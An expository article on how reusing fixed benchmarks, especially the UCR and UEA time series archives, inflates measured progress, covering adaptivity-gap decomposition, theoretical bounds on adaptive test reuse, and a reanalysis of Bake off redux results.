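# How reuse of a fixed benchmark inflates measured progress

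## What a reused benchmark measures, and how to define the inflation

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed collection of data together with a rule for scoring models on it. Researchers compare a new method's score with those of earlier methods and present a higher score as progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how this practice grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best published score. Most benchmarks stay the same for years while the methods change every few months. This keeps scores from different years comparable, but it also gives researchers time to learn which ideas happen to suit those particular examples, a danger that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists among the standing criticisms of the practice.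 Scores can then rise faster than the methods improve. Measuring the excess takes some care because scores on old and new data can differ for reasons unrelated to reuse.

### What a test score estimates

Classification is the simplest case. Each example has an input, such as a photograph or a heart trace, and a correct label. Developers fit a model to one set of labelled examples, the training set, and then score it on another, the test set, which they kept out of training. The score is usually accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. The sets are kept separate because a model can memorise its training examples and label them accurately without being able to label new ones.

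Researchers want to know a model's expected score, which is the accuracy it would reach over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. They can't observe this score, so they use the test score as an estimate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, state that this works when the test set is large enough and the model does not depend on it. The test examples are then like a random sample of voters in an opinion poll, and ordinary sampling theory gives the margin of error. For a model that labels 90% of 2,000 test images correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%.

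The condition fails as soon as someone uses test scores to decide which model to keep. Suppose that 20 models would each label 80% of new examples correctly, and that a researcher scores all of them on the same 100 test examples. If the models err independently, their scores will vary by chance around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 20 will typically reach about 87%. A paper that reports this score overstates the winner's accuracy by about 7 points, even though nobody trained on a test example or altered a label. On new examples, the winner would score about 80%. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect, and there are theoretical limits on how large it can get.

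### The time series archives

Research on time series classification is a long natural experiment in benchmark reuse. A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as a household's power demand over a day, and the task is to label the whole series. According to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), most papers in the field's first decade tested on a single artificial dataset that their authors had created, so nobody could compare rival methods. Eamonn Keogh's laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, responded in 2002 with the UCR archive. It grew gradually from 16 datasets to 45, then expanded to 85 in 2015 and to its present 128 in 2018. Every dataset records a single variable. GunPoint, for instance, records the hand motion of two actors, and the classifier must tell whether the actor is drawing a gun or pointing a finger. The archive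 is still the de facto standard, and developers also use it to compare recent pretrained models.

Each dataset comes with one fixed division into training and test series. The curators wanted exact reproducibility, so that anyone who reruns a method that involves no randomness must get the same number, and any discrepancy points to a bug or a misunderstanding. The drawback is that results depend heavily on small test sets. The Beef dataset, for example, has 30 training and 30 test series. Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016), in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, report that a researcher ran the same deterministic algorithm as they had and got accuracies that differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets. They traced the differences to rounding, since one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight. When they averaged results over many random divisions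 of the data, the significant differences disappeared.

That algorithm was 1-NN DTW (one-nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping), by far the field's most popular baseline. It finds the training series most similar to a new series and copies its label. To measure how similar two series $a$ and $b$ of length $m$ are, dynamic time warping fills a grid whose cell $(i,j)$ holds $(a_i-b_j)^2$. A path crosses the grid from cell $(1,1)$ to cell $(m,m)$, moving forward by at most one place in each series at every step, and the distance between the two series is the smallest sum of cell values along any such path. The diagonal path compares the two series at the same moments, so its sum is the squared Euclidean distance. A path that leaves the diagonal stretches one series against the other, so two heartbeats of the same shape still match when one comes slightly late.

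In 1-NN DTW, a window limits how far the warping path can move from the diagonal. The archive's curators choose the window by hiding each training series in turn, predicting its label from the rest, and keeping the smallest window that gives the fewest errors. This procedure doesn't use the test set, so 1-NN DTW is a useful fixed point for judging later methods, whose designers had years of published test scores to learn from.

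*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the UEA archive, which does the same job for series with several variables, such as the channels of a brain recording. Its 30 datasets also have fixed training and test sets. Two of the test sets contain only 15 series, so a single series moves the score on either one by 6.7 points. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) found 155 peer-reviewed papers that proposed new algorithms and tested them on the archive, 54 of them from 2025 alone. Only 26 of the 155 reported repeated splits of the data. The same paper enlarges the collection to 133 problems and renames it Multiverse.

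### Three routes to a misleading score

Adaptive reuse happens across a whole field. One group publishes a method with its test scores. Other groups drop the ideas that scored badly, build on those that scored well, and score their own variants on the same test sets. This selection between papers happens even if each paper tunes its method on training data alone and uses the test set once. In the 2016 bake-off, Bagnall and colleagues warned that the danger grows with every use of a fixed set of problems, and called new data "the only real route to detecting genuine improvement". In the sequel, *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) observed that the evidence for every method they compared came from the same 112 UCR datasets or a subset of them, so they gathered 30 newer datasets for their final comparison. Both bake-offs also use repeated random splits, which average out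 the luck of any one split but are a weak defence against adaptive reuse, because the reshuffled series are still the ones that guided the field.

Test-split selection happens within a single paper. Dau and colleagues describe an open form, in which researchers stop training when test accuracy peaks, and a less obvious one, in which they choose a "default" setting to match test results they have already seen. The open form is easy with neural networks because training produces many intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Test scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so the highest score is partly luck. The usual remedy is to make such choices on a validation set, a portion of the data reserved for that purpose. *RTSM* (2026), a paper on multivariate time series, reports results on all 30 UEA datasets under this rule. It selects the model and checkpoint using validation data alone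 and uses the official test set only for the final score. Readers can seldom confirm that a paper followed the rule unless its code is public, and Middlehurst and colleagues found a clear pointer to source code in only about half of the papers they surveyed.

Contamination can inflate a score without any selection. Language models train on text from the web, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers, so test items can enter the training data without anyone deciding to include them. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Memorised answers would produce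 such a gap, but so would developers using the public score to guide tuning, so the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The distortions differ in what it takes to remove them. An outsider with the code can undo test-split selection by rerunning a paper's experiments with a clean validation set. Rerunning doesn't correct for adaptive reuse, because the bias comes from the choice of method, and the same method will get the same inflated score again. Contamination affects the trained model, and only retraining without the test items reliably removes it.

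A test that measures the wrong thing is a separate problem. The UCR dataset PigAirwayPressure comes from an experiment on whether airway pressure reveals internal bleeding, but as Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, the task in the archive's version is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity, meaning the test does not measure what people take it to measure. New recordings with the same labels would not expose the fault, because scores might be just as high on them and still have no bearing on bleeding.

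### From a drop in score to inflation of progress

The direct way to look for damage from reuse is to collect a fresh test set, with examples that no developer of the compared models has used, and to score old models on it. They often do worse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set and $D$ the source of its examples, let $S'$ be the fresh test set and $D'$ its source, and let $a$ stand for the model's accuracy on a test set or its expected accuracy on a source. Then

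$$a_S - a_{S'} = (a_S - a_D) + (a_D - a_{D'}) + (a_{D'} - a_{S'}).$$

(The original uses error rates, which reverses the signs.) The term $a_S - a_D$ is the adaptivity gap, the score on the reused test set minus the expected score on new examples from the same source. All three routes contribute to it. Luck in the old test set also affects it, but luck is about as likely to lower the gap as to raise it, whereas reuse tends to raise it. The distribution gap, $a_D - a_{D'}$, is the part of the drop caused by the fresh examples differing in kind or difficulty from the old ones. The remaining term, $a_{D'} - a_{S'}$, is sampling noise in the fresh set. With 10,000 fresh examples, this noise stays within about 1 point 95% of the time, so it cannot account for a drop of 10 points.

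The other two terms are much harder to tell apart. Both contain $a_D$, which nobody can observe, so for a single model the drop gives one equation with two unknowns. Recht and colleagues therefore compare many models from different years. If reuse caused the drop, later models should show larger drops, since their designers had more old scores to learn from.

Inflation of progress puts this comparison into a number. Take an older model A and a newer model B, with scores $o_A$ and $o_B$ on the old test set and $f_A$ and $f_B$ on the fresh one. Then

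$$\text{inflation} = (o_B - o_A) - (f_B - f_A).$$

This is the gain measured on the old benchmark minus the gain measured on fresh data. It equals $(o_B - f_B) - (o_A - f_A)$, which is B's drop minus A's drop. Haimes and colleagues call one model's drop "benchmark inflation", so inflation of progress is the difference between two models' benchmark inflation. Every model in a field can have large benchmark inflation while the measured progress is accurate. The table gives four invented cases, with scores in percent.

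| Case | Older model A, old → fresh | Newer model B, old → fresh | Gain on old set | Gain on fresh set | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model drops 10 points | 80 → 70 | 90 → 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the newer model drops | 80 → 80 | 90 → 84 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Harder fresh items, low scores | 50 → 16 | 70 → 32 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Harder fresh items, high scores | 80 → 44 | 95 → 74 | 15 | 30 | −15 |

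If every model scores 10 points lower on fresh data, B's 90% on the old benchmark overstates its accuracy, but the measured gap between A and B is still correct. This is a minor problem for a research field that mostly wants to know which methods to pursue, but a serious one for someone who needs to know whether a model clears a fixed threshold.

When only the newer model's score drops on fresh data, B's gain is 10 points on the old benchmark and 4 on the fresh data, so the inflation is 6 points, or 60% of the reported gain. This estimate is noisy because it combines four scores. With 1,000 examples in each test set and independent sampling errors, its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 10.6 points. The interval is usually narrower when both models are scored on the same examples, because their sampling errors tend to be positively correlated. Many UCR and UEA test sets are so small that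 an estimate from one dataset is too noisy to be useful, and only an average over many datasets can be informative.

The 6 points are not necessarily due to reuse, even though B came later and its designers could see how A had scored. Under the decomposition, inflation equals B's adaptivity gap minus A's, plus B's distribution gap minus A's, plus noise. A positive figure may mean that B's designers fitted the old test set. It may equally mean that the fresh examples are of a kind that hurts B more, for instance because B relies on a background cue that was common in the old photographs and is rare in the new ones. A figure of zero does not rule out an effect of reuse either. Recht and colleagues concede that adaptation to the test set might raise every model's score on it by roughly the same amount, which no comparison between models would show.

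A change in difficulty is enough to move the figure even when no model relies on any special cue. In a simple model from the same paper, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of test items follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The last two rows of the table come from this formula with $\sigma=0$ and a rise of one unit in $\mu$. There is no adaptivity gap anywhere in them. Two models that scored 50% and 70% show 4 points of inflation, and two that scored 80% and 95% show minus 15, although the shift in difficulty is identical. The S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same difference in skill is worth more percentage points in some places than in others.

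The analyst can remove part of this artefact by applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each accuracy before subtracting. The gain of B over A then becomes $(s_B-s_A)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, which does not depend on the mean difficulty. A change in the spread of difficulty still distorts the result, as does any difference in kind between old and fresh items. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration of how such patterns could arise, not as the true explanation.

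Separating reuse from difficulty therefore requires information beyond the four scores. The cleanest source is a random part of the original collection that its makers withheld from the start, because the distribution gap is then zero by construction. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for the two image benchmarks they studied. Competitions on the website Kaggle come close. Entrants repeatedly see their rank on one held-out set, and the organizers use a separate set only once, to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions.

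Where no reserve exists, Haimes and colleagues use models that finished training before the public benchmark appeared. These models cannot have adapted to it, so if they do equally well on both sets of questions, the sets are probably equally hard. The two scores differed by 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points for the three older models they tried, with margins of error between 2.8 and 8 points, so the check could miss a modest difference in difficulty. The older models were also much weaker than the ones under suspicion, so their scores give little evidence about questions that only a strong model can answer.

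## How large the inflation can get in theory

When fresh examples come from exactly the same source as the old ones, any drop in score beyond sampling noise is an adaptivity gap. Probability theory gives an upper limit on this gap, which depends on the number of test items and the number of models scored. The limit is fairly low if developers chose all the models before seeing any scores, and much higher if they chose some models after seeing scores.

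### Models chosen in advance

Take $k$ models that developers fixed before anyone scored them on $n$ test items, and write $a_S(f)$ and $a_D(f)$ for a model's test accuracy and expected accuracy. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance that the two differ by more than $t$ at no more than $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ models is at most the sum of the separate chances:

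$$\Pr\left(\max_j\,|a_S(f_j)-a_D(f_j)|>t\right)\le 2k\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability $\beta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Quadrupling the number of test items halves this margin, while squaring the number of models raises it by a factor of at most 1.4. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, prove that no scoring method can improve on this order in every case, even for models fixed ahead of time.

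The formula gives a loose bound because it has to hold for models of any accuracy. ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, has 50,000 test images. For a test set of that size, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of about 550 models are all within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates the probabilities exactly for models that are 75.6% accurate and finds that the same guarantee covers 257,397 of them.

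A reader who sees only the winning score needs to know how much the score of the best of $k$ models overstates its accuracy on average. If 200 models would each label 70% of new examples correctly and are scored on 100 items, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores nearly 83%, about 12.6 points above its true accuracy.

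Real models share many of their mistakes, and picking the highest scorer inflates the result only through the luck they don't share. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 12.6 points to about 5.6. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would leave an excess of about 8 points on the 100-item test. The correlation is probably higher among variants of a single design.

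Test set size matters far more than any of this. With 50,000 items and models that are 75% accurate, the standard error of each model's score is 0.19 points, and the highest-scoring of 200 independent models scores only about half a point above its true accuracy.

This excess inflates measured progress only if the newer model had more chances to be lucky than the older one. A baseline such as 1-NN DTW, whose settings come from training data alone, has no such excess. On the 100-item test, a newer model picked from 200 correlated candidates would therefore show about 5.6 points of false progress over it. If the older model was itself the best of 20 candidates, it has its own excess, and the inflation is only about 1.8 points.

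### What one look at the scores adds

Researchers do look at scores before they choose the next model. Blum and Hardt show how much this can matter with a deliberate attack on a two-class test. The attacker needs no model and never looks at the test inputs. A simple version has four steps:

1. Toss a coin to guess a label for every test item, and repeat this to get $k$ complete sets of guesses.
2. Submit each set and note its score.
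3. If a set scored below 50%, swap all its labels, which lifts it above 50%.
4. Take the majority vote of the $k$ sets on every item, and submit the result.

(In the original, the attacker discards the low-scoring sets instead of swapping their labels. The gain grows at the same rate.)

A set of random guesses misses 50% by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average, in one direction or the other. After the swap, every miss is upwards. On 10,000 items each set is therefore right about 50.4% of the time, and with 400 sets an item gets 201.6 correct votes on average. The standard deviation is 10 votes, so this small surplus is enough to make the majority right on about 56% of items. On 100 items, each set is right 54% of the time, the average rises to 216 correct votes, and the majority is right on about 94%. In general the final score is close to

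$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where the approximation on the right holds while the gain is small.

The true accuracy is still 50%, because the votes are no better than coin tosses on new examples. Blum and Hardt tried their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Its score was strongly inflated on those 4,000 and stayed near chance on the other 8,000.

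The attacker fixed all 400 sets of guesses in advance, and only the final vote depended on the scores. Without that vote, the attacker could have reported the best single set, which would score about 51.5% on 10,000 items. The vote, a single adaptive step, raised the gain from 1.5 points to 6.

A cleverer attacker could not do much better. An exact score on $n$ items can take only $n+1$ values, so an analyst who follows a fixed rule can arrive at no more than $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different models by round $k$. Mania and colleagues treat all of these models as fixed in advance and apply the earlier kind of bound. The term $\ln k$ then becomes roughly $k\ln(n+1)$, and the margin grows to the order of $\sqrt{k\ln(n+1)/n}$, which matches the attack except for the logarithm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a more general result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.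 If all the earlier results fit into $b$ bits, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most $2^b$. One exact score on 10,000 items carries up to 13.3 bits, so the guarantee weakens quickly as scores accumulate.

The attack is weaker when there are more classes, because a random guess is less informative. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with $m$ equally plausible labels per item, an attacker needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many queries for the same gain. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt also attacked ImageNet, using a good model's output to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attempt gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries. The formula above gives a gain of about 10 points for the same number of queries on a two-class test of the same size, where the attacker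 starts from random guesses.

### Averaging over many datasets

The time series archives have small test sets but many of them, and papers usually report an average. Whether averaging helps depends on what researchers selected. Suppose that an archive has 100 datasets with 100 test items each, and that 200 candidate settings of a method would all reach 70% on new examples from every dataset. Let $e_{jd}$ be the luck of candidate $j$ on dataset $d$. A researcher who picks one candidate for the whole archive gets the excess on the left, and one who picks a candidate for each dataset gets the excess on the right:

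$$\max_j\frac1{100}\sum_d e_{jd}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac1{100}\sum_d\max_j e_{jd}.$$

On the left, good and bad luck on different datasets largely cancel before the researcher chooses, so the archive works like a single test of 10,000 items, with a standard error of 0.46 points. On the right, the researcher chooses the best result on each dataset before averaging. Each of the 100 results is then inflated by about 12.6 points, and so is their average.

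| Test data | What the researcher selects | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 100 items | Best of 200 | 12.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 datasets of 100 items | Best of 200, the same one for all datasets | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 datasets of 100 items | Best of 200, separately for each dataset | 12.6 points | 5.6 points |
| One dataset of 50,000 items | Best of 200 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

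The first three rows assume 70% accuracy and the last assumes 75%. The general bound leads to the same conclusion, because choosing separately for each dataset gives $200^{100}$ combinations. The logarithm of that number is 100 times the logarithm of 200, which cancels the benefit of having 100 times as many items.

So a long list of datasets protects well against luck in the choice of a method, but not against test-split selection within each dataset. Using the official test score to decide when to stop training is selection within each dataset, because a neural network is trained separately, with separate checkpoints, on every one. The same distinction applies to the majority-vote attack. With 400 queries, an attacker who sees only the archive average reaches about 56%, while one who sees a score for every dataset can attack them all at once and reach about 94%. Time series papers commonly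 publish these separate scores.

### Differential privacy and noisy scores

Exact scores stop being trustworthy after about $n$ adaptive queries. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a paper that circulated from 2014, found that deliberately blurred scores last much longer. Their argument uses differential privacy, a property that computer scientists devised to protect individuals in databases. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, a procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

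$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]$$

for every set of possible results $O$ and every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no result can become more than about 10.5% likelier because of a single record.

Developers can overfit a test set only if their choice of model depends on the particular items in it. If they choose through a differentially private procedure, swapping one test item for a fresh one barely changes the probability that they choose any given model. The chosen model's expected success is therefore almost the same on the old item as on the fresh one. This holds for every item and therefore for the average score. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average. If $\varepsilon\le t/2$ and $n\ge 12\ln(4/\beta)/t^2$, the chosen model's test score is within $t$ of its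 expected score except with probability $\beta$.

Two properties make this useful for a whole field. First, anything developers compute from private results is also private, so they can choose the next model however they like, as long as they see the test set only through the private scores. Second, the privacy loss from successive scores adds up predictably. To hide one item among $n$, the organiser adds random noise of size about $1/(n\varepsilon_0)$ to each score, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the privacy loss from releasing that score. Under a slightly relaxed definition of privacy, which permits a tiny probability of failure, the total loss from $k$ scores is about $\sqrt k\,\varepsilon_0$. Keeping the total at $\varepsilon$ therefore requires noise of about $\sqrt k/(n\varepsilon)$ per score, which remains small until $k$ approaches $n^2$.

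This raises the limit from about $n$ queries to about $n^2$. Feldman and colleagues express the same improvement as a drop in worst-case error from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that can answer a number of queries exponential in $n$, but its running time grows with the number of possible data points, which is enormous for photographs or long time series.

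The constants are much less encouraging than the growth rates. For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the condition on $n$ above requires about 5,300 test items. For a margin of 1 point it requires about 526,000, more than ten times the size of the ImageNet test set. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tightened several such bounds but found that they still often failed to beat simply splitting the test set into pieces and using a new piece for each query. For one common kind of noise, a concrete attack with 5,000 items and up to 50,000 queries produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of the improved bound, so loose mathematics was not the main reason for the bound's weakness.

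### Why nobody can promise much more than $n^2$ queries

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive queries from an arbitrary analyst. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$, which is the number of queries that adding noise to the answers can handle, apart from logarithmic factors. Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Both also need the number of dimensions in the data to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of items, which is a mild condition. If the dimension is about $n^2$ or higher, Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even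 to methods with unlimited computing power.

In both proofs, the analyst uses a fingerprinting code to work out from the answers which items are in the test set. Such a code was originally a scheme for marking copies of a film so that its distributor could trace a pirated copy to the people who leaked it. Here the test items correspond to the leakers, because any accurate answer that depends only on those items reveals some of them. Encryption hides the part of each query that concerns other items, so the scoring method can't use it to learn about the wider population. Hardt and Ullman need about $n^2$ queries to expose one item, and they repeat this for almost every item. Steinke and Ullman's interactive code exposes all of them with about $n^2$ queries in total. After identifying the items, the analyst can easily construct a query on which they are badly unrepresentative.

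Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a rule without any randomness can do as well as noise if the analyst's computing power is limited. If the analyst has unlimited computing power, every such rule, including rounding, fails after on the order of $n\log n$ queries on some sufficiently large domain.

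### What the bounds leave open about honest researchers

All these limits are for the worst possible analyst. In the proofs of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman, the analyst already knows the true source of the data, which is what an honest researcher is trying to learn. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by separating whoever picks the data source from whoever asks the queries. Cohen and colleagues report that answering more than about $n^2$ queries remains hard even then. But the analyst in this model is still hostile, and hardly any researchers design classifiers to extract test labels.

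*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) tries to describe more ordinary behaviour by modelling an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new result. It derives bounds that range from the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ of fixed models to the full adaptive limit, depending on how the analyst uses past information. Rogers and colleagues point out that applying these bounds in practice is difficult because someone has to verify that the real analysts meet the conditions. Blum and Hardt offer a simpler reason for hope, which is that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, a reporting rule whose error grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

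An analyst can also inflate a result without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues give an example that most analysts would regard as routine. Someone has $n$ records of $d$ attributes, all pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She notes whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, and combines the attributes into one index with matching signs and equal weights, scaled so that the index also has standard deviation 1. Its true mean is 0, but its average on her data is about $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, or 1.6 for 400 attributes and 100 records. This is the majority-vote attack in another form, although she only kept what seemed to work. Feldman and colleagues also note that their attack resembles standard ways of combining models, but they think the versions that work on ImageNet are too elaborate to arise by accident.

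The bounds also require a value for $k$, which nobody knows for a public benchmark because papers omit most failed runs and researchers learn from other people's scores. Even with a known $k$, the bounds limit each model's adaptivity gap separately, whereas inflation of progress depends on the difference between two models' gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, although Dwork and colleagues had cited reports of significant overfitting in such competitions as a reason for developing their theory.

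## Comparing old and newer datasets in time series classification

The theoretical bounds limit how large inflation can get, but measuring it requires fresh data. In time series classification, *Bake off redux*, by Middlehurst and colleagues, comes closest to measuring it. They ran 40 classifiers on the 112 UCR datasets with series of equal length, sorted the classifiers into eight families, and then ran the best of each family on 30 newer datasets. For every dataset, they averaged accuracy over 30 different splits into training and test series.

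They had in mind their own method, HIVE-COTE, which they had developed for over five years, judging every change on these same UCR datasets. The archive also influenced the design through the Catch22 features, which part of HIVE-COTE 2 uses. Other researchers picked these 22 statistics from more than 7,700 candidates according to how well they classified UCR data.

The finalists work in quite different ways:

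- HIVE-COTE 2 (2021) pools the votes of four classifiers, each built on a different kind of pattern.
- MultiROCKET-Hydra (2022) slides thousands of short random patterns, called kernels, along a series and gives statistics about the matches to a linear classifier.
- RDST (2022) does much the same with short stretches copied at random from the training series.
- H-InceptionTime (2022) is a group of five deep neural networks with some hand-made filters for rises, falls and peaks.
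- WEASEL 2.0 (2023) converts short windows of a series into "words" and classifies the series by its word counts.
- QUANT (2023) cuts a series into fixed intervals and records the quantiles of the values in each.
- FreshPRINCE (2022) computes nearly 800 summary statistics of the whole series and trains an ensemble of decision trees on them.
- Proximity Forest (2019) is an ensemble of decision trees that sorts series by their similarity to training examples, using 11 distance measures of the same type as dynamic time warping.

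### How much of the gain survives

HIVE-COTE 2 averages 89.1% on the 112 datasets and 81.8% on the 30. The baseline, 1-NN DTW, averages 75.6% on the 112. Its average on the 30 comes to 69.9% when computed from the published table of results. The inflation of HIVE-COTE 2's gain is therefore

$$(89.1-75.6)-(81.8-69.9)=13.5-11.9=1.6\text{ points},$$

or about an eighth of the gain on the old datasets.

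Even this small figure is doubtful, because it depends on four datasets with known errors, Covid3Month and three FloodModeling sets. Middlehurst and colleagues made them from regression problems by dividing a continuous quantity into classes. They warn on the project page that the published table still contains some values from earlier versions of them. The published averages match the table, so they probably include the same outdated values. Without the four datasets, HIVE-COTE 2 leads 1-NN DTW by 13.8 points, slightly more than on the old archive.

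The next table shows the same calculation for all eight finalists. Numbers in brackets are ranks by average accuracy, and the last two columns show, in points, how much each method's gain over 1-NN DTW is inflated.

| Method | 112 UCR datasets | 30 newer datasets | Inflation, all 30 | Inflation without the four converted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | 89.1% (1) | 81.8% (2) | 1.6 | −0.2 |
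| MultiROCKET-Hydra | 88.4% (2) | 82.4% (1) | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| RDST | 87.6% (3) | 81.2% (4) | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| H-InceptionTime | 87.6% (4) | 78.3% (8) | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| WEASEL 2.0 | 87.4% (5) | 79.6% (6) | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| QUANT | 86.7% (6) | 81.0% (5) | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| FreshPRINCE | 85.5% (7) | 81.3% (3) | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Proximity Forest | 83.7% (8) | 79.5% (7) | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1-NN DTW | 75.6% | 69.9% | | |

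Without the converted datasets, only H-InceptionTime lost any of its lead over the baseline. It fell from fourth place to last because of a few very bad results. It scored about 75% on KeplerLightCurves (the brightness of stars) and ElectricDeviceDetection (X-ray data), below even 1-NN DTW, although it had the best score on three gesture datasets. It beat Proximity Forest on 16 of the 30 datasets but averaged 1.2 points less. FreshPRINCE rose from seventh place to third.

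Proximity Forest, the oldest finalist, had the smallest drop in average, 4.2 points, but publication date explains little of the variation among the others. QUANT and WEASEL 2.0 both date from 2023, yet QUANT's average fell by 5.7 points and WEASEL 2.0's by 7.8. This suggests that designers' growing knowledge of the archive was not the main cause of the drops, since the newest methods should then have lost most.

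### A different baseline gives a different answer

HIVE-COTE 2's lead over Proximity Forest shrinks from 5.4 points on the old datasets to 2.3 on the newer ones. The inflation, calculated from the unrounded leads, is 3.2 points, more than half of the original lead. HIVE-COTE 2 trails Proximity Forest on the four converted datasets, and leaving them out raises its lead on the newer datasets to 3.2 points and lowers the inflation to 2.3. The next table breaks down the leads by dataset origin.

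| Datasets | HIVE-COTE 2 | Lead over 1-NN DTW | Lead over Proximity Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 UCR datasets | 89.1% | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| All 30 newer datasets | 81.8% | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| 11 wholly new to the archive | 83.1% | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| 15 reformatted from the archive | 80.8% | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 converted from regression | 81.5% | −0.1 | −3.7 |

Only 11 of the 30 datasets are new to the archive. Another 15 were already in it, but most comparisons had left them out because their series had unequal lengths or missing values. Middlehurst and colleagues padded the short series and removed the incomplete ones. Researchers could have seen scores on these 15 datasets since 2018, so the datasets are less fresh than the 11 new ones.

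Reuse is one possible reason for HIVE-COTE 2's smaller lead over Proximity Forest. Another is that the newer collection contains more sensor and motion recordings, whereas outlines of objects in images dominate the old one. Across all 142 datasets, Proximity Forest ranks last of the eight methods on image outlines but fifth on sensor data. A shift towards sensor data would therefore narrow the gap even if nobody had reused a test set.

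The 1-NN DTW baseline is also flawed because, as the project page shows, it used a full warping window, which puts no limit on the warping. Bagnall and colleagues had noted in the first bake-off that tuning the window on training data raises accuracy significantly. A full window may hurt accuracy especially on the newer datasets, some of which have long or padded series. On two sets of vibration recordings from asphalt roads, with series of 2,371 and 4,201 points, 1-NN DTW scored 60% and 69%, while Proximity Forest reached 89% and 98%. If the baseline does unusually badly on the newer data, it hides inflation in every method compared with it.

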